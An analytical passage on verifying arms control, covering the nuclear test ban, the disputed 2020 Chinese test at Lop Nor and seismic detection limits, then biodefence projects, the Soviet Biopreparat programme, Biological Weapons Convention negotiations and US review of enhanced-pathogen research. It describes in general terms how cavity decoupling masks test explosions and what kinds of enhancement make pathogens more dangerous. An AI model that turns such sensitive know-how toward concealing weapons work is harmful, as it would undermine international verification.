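The treaty is also not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, a signatory must not defeat its object and purpose. Most lawyers would take this to rule out a test explosion, but it gives nobody a right to inspect. The duty is narrower than Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* suggests when it states that China and the United States must uphold the treaty because they signed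 it.

### What the monitoring network detects

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO in Vienna, already runs most of the planned monitoring system. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of 337 facilities. The facilities detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

The network's designers aimed to detect an explosion of about 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, says the network can now detect about 500 tonnes, or roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

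Smaller explosions are harder to identify because their signals fade into the vibration from wind, waves and traffic. There are also more events to confuse them with, since earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and mining blasts are numerous too. Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing different kinds of seismic wave, but a chemical explosion and a nuclear one of the same size look nearly identical. Radioactive gas would show that the explosion was nuclear, but a small test deep underground may leak none.

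The network cannot distinguish a subcritical experiment from a hydronuclear one, because each shakes the ground about as much as its chemical explosive would alone.

A country can also weaken the signal by firing a device inside a large cavity, a method called decoupling. A 1966 American test in a Mississippi salt cavity produced a signal about 70 times weaker than the same device would have produced if packed tightly into the salt. Few cavities would work as well. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* accepts that a masked or extremely small test might escape detection today, but describes this as a technical gap that more stations and better methods can narrow.

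### American charges before 2026

The US State Department's yearly report on how well other countries keep their arms control commitments has made stronger claims about Russia than about China. The report published in 2021 stated that Russia "has conducted nuclear weapons experiments that have created nuclear yield", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The report gave no dates or yields. It linked Russia's testing activity to both new warhead designs and the management of existing warheads.

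The State Department at first reported only "concerns" about China. Its 2020 report, quoted in the Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself*, listed possible preparations to use the Lop Nor site all year, explosive containment chambers, extensive digging and a lack of openness. A state preparing illegal tests would do these things, but so would one preparing many subcritical experiments, which also need tunnels, chambers and secrecy, so the list does little to distinguish between the two. The Federation of American Scientists complained at the time, in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, that the report offered little evidence.

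Russia and China reject the charges, and there is also some suspicion of the United States. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) refers to press reports that in 2020 officials in the first Trump administration discussed resuming explosive testing to gain leverage in arms talks.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

In October 2025, shortly before meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say what kind of test he meant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any nuclear test, soon said the tests would not involve nuclear detonations, according to Fine Day Radio's *US reveals details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. By Wright's account, the order changed little because the United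 States already ran subcritical experiments and missile test flights.

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave a different explanation in February 2026. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes him as saying that the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria on "yield-producing" explosions. Testing on an equal basis with them would mean American tests with a nuclear yield. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, and a foreign government could reasonably prepare for either.

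Moscow responded to Trump's order by asking officials for proposals on resuming its own tests. As of early October 2026, the United States had conducted no known nuclear test since the order, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired the day before. He also said that China had prepared for tests "in the hundreds of tons", but he gave no yield for the 2020 event. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes his statement as the first direct American accusation that China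 had violated its obligations as a signatory.

Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. This was only weak evidence against the charge, because the network would probably not have detected a decoupled test of a few hundred tonnes. Many readers nevertheless took the reply as a denial.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything else. Mining companies usually fire a series of charges a moment apart, but Yeaw said this signal looked like a single shot. Six days later in Geneva he was slightly more cautious, calling it a "probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear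 test* (2026).

In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far too weak for the organisation to judge their cause from its own data. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, although positions for such faint signals can be badly wrong. Two events do not rule out a nuclear test, but they do not fit well with Yeaw's description of a single explosion.

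A rough calculation shows how little the magnitude settles. From Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, seismologists derived this relation for explosions in hard rock:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes)

A magnitude of 2.75 gives about 5 tonnes of TNT. If a cavity had weakened the signal by the full factor of 70, the yield would have been nearly 400 tonnes, which matches DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". But about 5 tonnes of ordinary explosive, fired without a cavity, would fit just as well. (Seismologists fitted the relation to much larger explosions, so either figure could be wrong several times over.)

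Even if Yeaw is right that it was a single explosion, it may not have been nuclear, because test sites have other reasons to set off single charges. On 30 September 2026, NNSA fired a large chemical explosive underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Scripps News gives its size as 16 tons and describes it as the second in a series designed to mimic the alleged Chinese test. A distant Chinese seismologist could have drawn the same conclusion about this explosion that Yeaw drew about the Chinese one. The experiment is itself dual-use, because measurements of how well a cavity hides an explosion would also help someone who wanted to hide one. Publishing the data or inviting foreign observers would be evidence for NNSA's stated purpose.

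The US government may have better evidence than it has released. A former senior official told Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, that the government had declassified information about the test. The declassification might explain why the State Department's annual reports did not mention the event, even in April 2025. But *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the US accusation. In October Kimball still considered the data from the CTBTO and other civilian networks inconclusive.

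China's foreign ministry called the allegation "outright lies" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to restart its own tests (AFP's *China rejects US claims of secret nuclear tests* (2026)). Russia also dismissed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026). Both sides have motives to slant their accounts. The published evidence supports a small disturbance near the test site, possibly an explosion, but the claim that it was a nuclear test rests on secret intelligence.

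If China did explode a device with a yield of several hundred tonnes, maintenance would be an unconvincing explanation. The American safety experiments of 1958 to 1961 needed only a tiny fraction of that yield, and China has maintained its arsenal since 1996 without an acknowledged test.

### How states could check an experiment

If the treaty entered into force, a member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious event. If at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members agreed, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres. An inspection would help investigate a hidden explosion of hundreds of tonnes, but it would help much less in determining whether k went above 1 for an instant during an experiment in a sealed steel vessel.

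For these cases Kimball (2025) and others want the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures now. Campaigners suggested the idea as long ago as 2005, and some governments called it premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, said that the United States was open to letting other countries observe its subcritical experiments with radiation detectors if they allowed the same. The main options are:

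| Measure | What it would show | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | The time and place of a declared experiment | The pace of the programme |
| Seismometers near the site | Much smaller explosions than the global network can identify | Unrelated military blasts |
| Visits | Tunnels, cavities, vessels and instruments | The layout and the quality of the measuring equipment |
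| Radiation measurements | Whether many more nuclei split than a dying chain could explain | The type and amount of plutonium, and how the device performed |

Advance notice of a blast doesn't establish whether a nuclear chain reaction occurred, but it makes the other measures more useful. If China had announced a chemical blast for the morning of 22 June 2020, others could have checked whether it explained the signal detected in Kazakhstan. If every side had promised to announce such blasts, an unannounced one would also be more suspicious.

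Nearby seismometers would also have helped with the 2020 dispute. Yeaw said China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its Nevada site. Like secrecy in general, that refusal is only weak evidence of cheating.

Radiation measurements provide the most direct evidence on the legal question. Detectors outside the vessel can count neutrons during the experiment. Afterwards, inspectors can look for gamma rays from the fragments of split nuclei (fission products) left inside the vessel. A chain reaction that multiplied a thousandfold leaves far more fragments than one that died out. But a detailed gamma-ray spectrum also reveals what the plutonium is made of, and the timing of the neutrons could show how a secret assembly behaved. Engineers can reduce what is disclosed by building a device that takes the full measurement but displays only "above" or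 "below" an agreed threshold. Both countries then have to trust the device, and each will worry that the other has tampered with it.

Under all these measures, visitors see only the experiments they are invited to see, so a host could run a permitted experiment for them and a forbidden one a month later. Permanent seismometers cannot solve this problem for hydronuclear tests, which are too small for them to detect.

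They also do not show an experiment's purpose. A perfect radiation measurement would confirm that an experiment stayed subcritical, but not whether it tested a forty-year-old part or a new one. To learn that, visitors would have to know what was in the vessel, which is what every weapons laboratory most wants to keep secret. Evidence about purpose would more likely come from military requirements and planning papers, as it did with the W76's fuze.

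Scripps News reported in October 2026 that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. One source said the Chinese had raised the idea first, and some former officials suspected that they did so to create goodwill before a summit. The United States would be open to discussing visits to test sites, and was working on a proposal to verify that no low-yield testing takes place at nuclear sites.

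Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin then met in Shenzhen in November. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* found no timetable for it. Trump told Reuters afterwards that an agreement to limit weapons would be very hard to reach, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026).

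### Laser-fusion buildings seen from space

Some of the research that replaced explosive testing happens far from the test sites. The National Ignition Facility, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, focuses 192 laser beams on a target containing a pellet of hydrogen fuel. The fuel becomes so hot and dense that its nuclei fuse, as they do in part of a thermonuclear weapon. In December 2022, a shot that delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to the target released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

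That is about the energy of three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT, and more nuclear energy than some hydronuclear experiments release. Yet the United States does not regard such a shot as a nuclear explosion under the treaty. The five powers' understanding, as Kimball describes it, concerns fission chain reactions, and the pellet contains no fissile material. Because the definition is left to governments, a strict reader of the words "zero yield" might object.

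In January 2025 Reuters reported that Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, had found what looked like a facility of this kind in satellite images of Mianyang, in south-western China. He saw four outlying bays, apparently for lasers, around a central experiment hall that he estimated was about 50% bigger than its American counterpart. Laser fusion is a good guess because few other buildings need long halls that converge on a single chamber.

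The images cannot show what the scientists will study. This type of laser can produce data for checking old warheads, designing new ones, fusion power or astrophysics. Scientists at the American facility have used the same beams for research on weapons, energy and basic science. Outsiders who know the facility's floor plan, cost and many of its results still disagree about how much it helps warhead designers.

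A facility's location is some evidence of its purpose, but it can't separate maintenance from new weapons work. Mianyang is home to the academy that designs China's warheads, so a facility there is likely linked to weapons. But Livermore also designs warheads, and American officials describe its laser as a tool for maintaining the stockpile. Anyone who accepts that account needs evidence beyond location to conclude that the Mianyang facility is for new weapons.

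Records of how the laser is used would be better evidence. Outsiders could ask how many shots go to secret work, whether university scientists get time on the machine, and which results appear in journals. American and Chinese officials have discussed visits that would include American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. A tour of the Mianyang hall could confirm that it contains lasers, but visitors would learn more about the lasers' purpose from a year's list of experiments.

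## Biodefence and the study of biological threats

The 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised never to have biological weapons, but they may study germs to protect people. A country that wants protection has good reason to study the germs an enemy would choose. The convention has no measurable threshold for separating legal research from weapons work, whereas a government trying to prove its nuclear experiments legal would at least know to check whether a chain reaction sustains itself.

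### What the treaty bans and permits

Article I, the core of the convention, has two parts. The first applies the general purpose criterion to germs and toxins. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep them except in types and quantities that they can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example by vaccination.) A laboratory that makes anthrax vaccine may therefore keep anthrax bacteria in the amounts its work needs. The second part forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, and it makes no exception for protection.

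Neither part mentions research. The list of forbidden acts starts with "develop", so members may study a dangerous germ, but they have never agreed where study ends and development begins. American policy rests on a directive that Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, issued in November 1969, before the treaty existed. As Enemark recounts, the directive allowed research into offensive biological warfare where this was "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required", but did not specify which research qualified. A 1975 memorandum added studies of the country's vulnerability. It did not expressly permit creating new pathogens or working on turning them into weapons.

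In 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, told a Senate committee that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By the mid-2000s American agencies were doing or planning work in all of these areas and calling it defensive. The treaty had not changed, but the official view of what it allowed had become much broader.

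Such work, usually called threat assessment, means studying possible attacks to prepare defences against them. Some of it involves no germs. Scientists at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, used a computer to simulate a smallpox release in a city, and their results helped officials compare vaccinating everyone with vaccinating only those at risk. At the other extreme, a team builds and tests a weapon that an attacker might use.

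There is a serious case for at least some of this. Defenders who never try out an attack have to guess how much vaccine to buy and what a detector must detect. Officials who knew of a specific threat and chose not to study it would deserve much of the blame if the attack came. After anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, federal spending on biodefence rose from $414 million in that fiscal year to $7.6 billion in 2005. Most of the work was plainly protective, such as training emergency crews and equipping hospitals. The controversy is about the small part that imitated an attacker.

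### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed that the United States had been running three secret projects of this kind. Enemark warns that their work appears to be the only public source on all three projects. The legal arguments therefore concern what the journalists reported.

| Project | Reported work | Defensive purpose | Main objection |
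|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision (1997–2000) | Built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, filled with stand-ins for real pathogens | Learn how dangerous the Soviet weapon would be | The treaty bans delivery devices whatever the motive |
| Bacchus (1999–2000) | Set up a small production plant with goods on open sale and made harmless bacteria in it | Find out whether a terrorist could do this unnoticed | The same plant could have made a deadly agent |
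| Jefferson (early 2001) | Set out to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made resistant to a vaccine | Prepare countermeasures to a known threat | A germ that defeats a vaccine has no peaceful use |

Clear Vision divided officials before it became public. Some government lawyers argued that the tests were legal as long as nobody intended to attack anyone. Other officials replied that a weapon is by definition meant to do harm.

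Enemark sides with the second group, since he reads the clause as banning devices because of their design, whatever the intention behind them. James Leonard, who led the original American negotiators, gave a practical reason for the strict wording. If members could build delivery devices for defence, he argued, any of them could have assembled all the components of a weapon and called the work defensive. An American criminal law of 1990, however, exempts delivery systems held for peaceful purposes, and Enemark thinks this difference may have led officials to believe Clear Vision was legitimate. Enemark's reading is the better one, though it is so severe that even a museum could not keep an old bomblet.

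The case against Bacchus is weaker. Enemark considers its legality questionable at best, since the government had assembled everything it needed to make a weapon agent except the dangerous microbe. But the second part of Article I covers equipment *designed* for hostile use, and Bacchus deliberately used ordinary equipment. Its critics have a better argument that the project taught its staff how to build such a plant without attracting notice, which is a new ability even if all of them were trying to stop terrorists.

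Jefferson is the easiest to defend. The resistant strain already existed, and its makers had described it in a scientific journal in 1997, so the Americans were copying a known threat. They planned to produce a gram or less. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether the American vaccine still worked against the strain without holding some of it, though a military laboratory that holds vaccine-resistant anthrax will always look suspicious.

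The need is much less obvious when scientists create a pathogen that nobody is known to possess. Susan Wright, a historian of biological weapons policy, has argued that without evidence of a threat there is no protective reason to make such an organism. Jonathan Tucker, another specialist, warned of "mirror-imaging", in which defenders assume that an enemy would solve a technical problem the way they would. Because a germ can be modified in endless ways, defenders can always imagine another version to prepare for, and a defence against any one of them may never be needed against a real attack. A country could end up, as Enemark puts it, in an arms race with itself. But defenders who wait for firm evidence may be too late. Enemark proposes investing more in treatments that work against many germs and in detecting new diseases quickly, neither of which requires guessing what an enemy will choose.

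The United States did not mention any of the three projects in its annual declarations to other treaty members before the journalists exposed them. A government can reasonably keep the results of threat assessment secret, but hiding the existence of the work is harder to justify. In 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations recommended that defence programmes disclose the types and locations of their activities, even if they kept the results confidential.

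Other governments also noticed a double standard. In 2005 the US State Department cited Chinese military papers on how germs behave in the air among its reasons for suspecting a Chinese weapons programme, even though China had published them. In 2004 an official of a new American biodefence centre had presented a list of the centre's tasks, from acquiring and modifying agents to packaging and dispersing them. Enemark found the wording identical to a description of an offensive programme.

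### The Soviet programme and what its staff believed

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, the network that hid much of its biological weapons programme, in 1973, the year after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The military funded Biopreparat to develop new biological weapons, but to outsiders it looked like a state pharmaceutical enterprise that developed vaccines. The disguise worked because most vaccines contain an inactivated part of the germ they protect against, so a legitimate vaccine factory also has to grow that germ in bulk.

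The American projects shared several features with the Soviet programme, including secrecy, an interest in delivery and work on resistant strains. But the Soviet programme was far larger, and it kept factories ready to mass-produce agents if war came. Nothing in the published accounts of the American projects suggests a stockpile or a plan to use one.

American biodefence may have helped to keep the Soviet programme going. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans were only hiding the same work better. Other veterans of the programme have given similar accounts. If these accounts are right,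 each side's defensive laboratories worried the other, and the Soviet side responded by building weapons.

This evidence is a good guide to what the staff believed but a poor guide to why the leadership continued the programme. Defectors who write memoirs tend to present their past work as a response to someone else's. Enemark offers the theory only as a possibility. Powerful people at home also benefited from the programme, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s the military leaders who managed it obstructed efforts by Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin to shut it down. People in that position would have found it convenient to believe in a secret American programme.

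The Soviet analysts also seem to have weighed their evidence badly. A country that was faking disarmament would be unlikely to burn its whole stockpile and dismiss its experts, so they should have treated both actions as strong evidence that America's disarmament was real. In December 1991 Alibek joined a delegation to former American weapons sites, and he later wrote that what he saw there convinced him the offensive programme was over.

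### What defectors and visitors found

Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989. He disclosed who gave the orders, which agents had priority and what the civilian institutes were for, none of which satellites could show. Alibek, who had held a more senior post at the top of the organisation, later added detail.

British and American officials used Pasechnik's account to press Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts turned them away from some rooms, citing quarantine. The visitors still saw test chambers built to withstand explosions, which a vaccine institute has little use for, and the hosts said some of these were for agricultural work. At a virus institute in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work on smallpox, and his superiors contradicted him. The world had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and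 by international agreement only one laboratory in the Soviet Union, in Moscow, was supposed to hold the virus.

The visitors learned as much from the poor explanations as from the equipment. They also knew what to ask because of information from Pasechnik, a defector. Without it, a team might have toured the same buildings and left with a few unanswered questions.

In 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities. The arrangement broke down within a few years. Foreign inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories, so they could not confirm that the military part of the programme had ended.

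### How well the usual signs discriminate

Secrecy does little to distinguish defensive from offensive work here too, since Biopreparat was secret but so were Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson. A false cover story is stronger evidence of offensive work, because a defensive laboratory may refuse to discuss its results but has much less reason to pose as a drug company, as Biopreparat did.

In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 laboratories worldwide that were so closed that they violated the Biological Weapons Convention. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), he offered no documented evidence. Russia had made a similar accusation about laboratories in Ukraine at the UN Security Council in 2022, and other countries rejected it. Even if the laboratories were as closed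 as Medvedev said, that would not show a violation, because Article I does not require openness and the convention has no inspections that a state could refuse.

Military control is also a weak sign of offensive work. Every army has a legitimate interest in protecting its soldiers from disease, and the Soviet Union put much of its offensive work under civilian management. Outsiders may still react to a laboratory's military ties. When Los Alamos and Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, planned classified work on dangerous germs, Enemark thought other countries might reasonably be nervous. That is a good reason to put biodefence somewhere else, but it is almost no evidence of what the scientists were doing.

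The scale of production is a better way to tell defensive work from weapons work. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, 2025) describes the best example, Iraq. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with documents showing that the country had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories raise bacteria, than its civilian needs could explain. The documents did not prove that Iraq had a weapons programme, but officials could not account for the surplus and eventually admitted to one. Scale has become a less useful sign as the technology has improved, because a small programme may never need a suspicious quantity of anything. High production is therefore stronger evidence of a weapons programme than low production is evidence against one.

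Work on delivery ought to be the most telling sign of an offensive programme, since medical work does not require bomblets, but it becomes less useful each time a defensive programme does it too. Clear Vision, which built a bomblet, was one such case if its stated purpose was the real one. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten offensive programmes test delivery devices and only one in fifty defensive programmes does. The likelihood ratio is 45, so an analyst who put the probability of an offensive programme at 20% would raise it to about 92% on learning of such tests. If one in five defensive programmes runs them, the ratio drops to 4.5 and she would raise it only to about 53%. A country that tests such devices for defence therefore makes that explanation more believable when a country with a real weapons programme offers it.

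Comparing the agents a programme studies with the vaccines it develops may not show whether the programme is defensive. A defender should be working on protection against whatever it studies, but an attacker also needs to protect its own side. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American officials became more worried about Iraqi anthrax when captured Iraqi soldiers turned out to have antibodies against it. Yet the United States was vaccinating its own troops against anthrax for the same war because it expected to be attacked, and Iraqi doctors testing American prisoners could have reached the same conclusion about the United States.

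A mismatch between work on an agent and work on defences against it is more informative than a match. If a laboratory keeps improving an agent and nobody in the country is working on a vaccine, treatment or detector for it, protection is a poor explanation for the laboratory's work. Outsiders would need a fairly complete list of both kinds of work to see this, and such a list is rarely available for secret programmes.

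### Annual declarations and the failed protocol

Such a list could start from a form the treaty's members already have. In 1986 they agreed that each country should send the others a set of declarations every year, known as confidence-building measures, and they extended the set in 1991. The declarations cover high-containment laboratories, national biodefence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and relevant laws. Nobody checks the answers, and a country that sends nothing faces no penalty.

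Many members have sent no declarations. In the mid-2000s, when Enemark called the declarations few and poor in quality, only about a third of members sent one in a typical year. The share has since risen to somewhat more than half. Some of the missing countries lack the staff to fill in the forms, so little can be inferred from a missing declaration. The American omissions before 2001 show that a declaration that looks complete can also be misleading. Declarations are most useful when someone can compare them with other evidence.

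Members tried to add such checks in the 1990s. In 1991 they set up VEREX, a group of government experts, which identified 21 possible verification measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites. From 1995 they negotiated a binding protocol to the treaty. It would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and allowed routine and unannounced visits, as well as investigations of suspicious outbreaks.

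The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. Opponents argued that the measures were not feasible and would do little to improve compliance. They had a point, because inspectors can visit only declared or suspected sites, and few foreign inspectors would have thought to visit Battelle, the contractor where Clear Vision's tests took place. But the visits of 1991 had shown that an imperfect inspection could still cast doubt on a cover story. The *New York Times* revealed the three American projects about six weeks after the rejection. The timing made it easy to suspect that Washington had rejected inspections to hide the projects, though it did not prove this.

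### The negotiations in 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 a conference of the treaty's members created a working group to consider seven topics, including declarations, compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block the result.

The group was meant to finish in December 2025 but closed its seventh session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It met again in February 2026 and held its ninth session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes broad support for the draft, with objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. On the first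 day, delegates reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, and the Brazilian chairman sent them home early to consider whether they wanted to be serious.

By the end of the week the members had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that the passage on annual declarations was complete and the one on verification nearly complete. But all of the agreement is provisional until the members accept the whole document. The verification passage sets out what further discussions might cover, so even full agreement would not create any inspections.

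The remaining disputes are only partly about weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that countries that import biological equipment want easier access to it for peaceful purposes, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Russia wants the group to consider its proposal that members declare their military laboratories abroad. The proposal serves Medvedev's campaign, but it might still be a sensible rule, since a declared laboratory is harder to portray as secret.

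The group has five working days left, at its tenth session from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's official meeting page, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The next five-yearly conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

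### Proposals for checking compliance

Specialists have used the opening to propose alternatives to the protocol that failed. Stiefel and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, doubt that full verification is feasible and look for measures between it and today's declarations. They separate three things that outsiders might try to learn about a country:

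- capacity, meaning its buildings, equipment, staff and money;
- capability, meaning the knowledge to use them for a weapon;
- intent.

Capacity is the most visible indicator, but also the easiest to misread. Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American biological weapons programme, has far more capacity now than it had then, yet the NTI paper regards its present work as peaceful.

Under one proposal, analysts would establish what ordinary research looks like in many kinds of data and then search for departures from it. On a visit, inspectors could sample surfaces and waste water, read laboratory notebooks and compare purchases with the declared work. From a distance, analysts could follow publications, patents, satellite pictures and trade statistics, although customs data usually show what a country imported and not which laboratory received it. The proposal's six recommendations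 include trial visits that combine sampling with protection for commercial secrets, better annual declarations, and a joint procedure for assessing compliance.

Zakaria and Naik (2025) wrote *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* for the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. They propose replacing a verdict of guilty or innocent with a scale that runs from full compliance, through "in process of building compliance", to purposeful non-compliance. A country that lacks trained staff would get help and could appeal against its rating. To spare governments more paperwork, assessors would combine the annual declarations with reports countries already make to the World Health Organization and under a UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction.

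The proposed scale deals sensibly with poor countries, but it could rate a competent violator too favourably. Much of what it would measure is good biosecurity, such as risk assessment and early warning of outbreaks, which a state with a secret weapons programme could also do well. The suggested warning signs include unusual outbreaks, a sudden burden on hospitals, new medical countermeasures and abrupt export controls, all of which appeared in 2020 because of COVID-19. An assessor who treated each as separate evidence of a weapon would have counted the same epidemic several times.

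NTI also published a four-tier rating from Bijl and colleagues. They admit that it can blur the line between carelessness and a deliberate violation, and that the treaty has no trained auditors to do the rating.

The NTI approach would work best in a case like Biopreparat, because it compares what a laboratory declares with what it does, and chambers for testing explosions are inconsistent with a declaration of vaccine work. It would work less well when the declaration is true. If the United States had announced in 1997 that it was testing a copy of a Soviet bomblet for defensive reasons, inspectors could have confirmed that this was true, but the members would still have disagreed about whether Article I allowed it.

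The six NTI recommendations do not include an agreement among governments on which threat assessments are off limits. Tucker suggested one such limit in the early 2000s. He wanted the American president to renounce making pathogens more dangerous for threat assessment, and to urge other countries to do the same. Scientists would lose some information about possible attacks, but an inspector who found an enhanced pathogen in a defence laboratory could report a broken promise without first working out what the pathogen was for.

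## Research on enhanced pathogens

Some civilian scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start. They usually publish their results, and hardly anyone suspects them of wanting a weapon, so nearly all of them would pass a test of intention. Under American rules for this work, reviewers instead ask before a project starts what result an expert would reasonably expect from it, whatever the scientists intend. The review happens early enough to stop the work, but the reviewers have to rely on a forecast.

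An enhanced pathogen is one that researchers have changed so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or resists treatment. The press often calls research that makes these changes "gain-of-function" research, a term that also covers a lot of harmless biology.

### From bird flu to a review committee

In 2011 a Dutch team and an American one announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals. Advisers to the US government asked the journals to leave out details, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012. Researchers in the field voluntarily stopped this work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

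The first rules came in March 2012 and applied to 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Reviewers looked for projects that would make one of them more lethal, more transmissible or otherwise more harmful. They could require a plan to reduce the risk, and if that was not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported that in September 2014 the government also required federally funded scientists working with the 15 agents to alert their institutions to possible problems.

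A list is easy to apply, but it needs updating. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not on the list. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or easier to spread through the air. The pause affected about twenty projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later let several resume, including work on animals in which scientists could test MERS treatments.

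The Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review framework in December 2017. The framework applied to any pathogen that researchers had made more virulent or more transmissible, if it was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. Natural strains did not count, and the framework exempted surveillance and vaccine production.

NIH staff first judged a proposal's scientific merit. If they "reasonably anticipated" that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind, they referred it to a committee in the department. The committee considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. It could advise NIH to fund the project, fund it with changes or reject it. NIH made the final decision. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles reasonable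 but wanted a stronger review process.

### What three reviews can show

By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. Two came from the teams behind the 2011 controversy.

The number of projects reviewed may be small because very few laboratories wanted to do such work. But the definition may also have been too narrow, NIH staff may have failed to refer projects that met it, or scientists may have redesigned their proposals to avoid a long review. The number does little to distinguish between these explanations. It does mean that the committee itself was not blocking much research, but we cannot tell from it how much research the prospect of a review discouraged.

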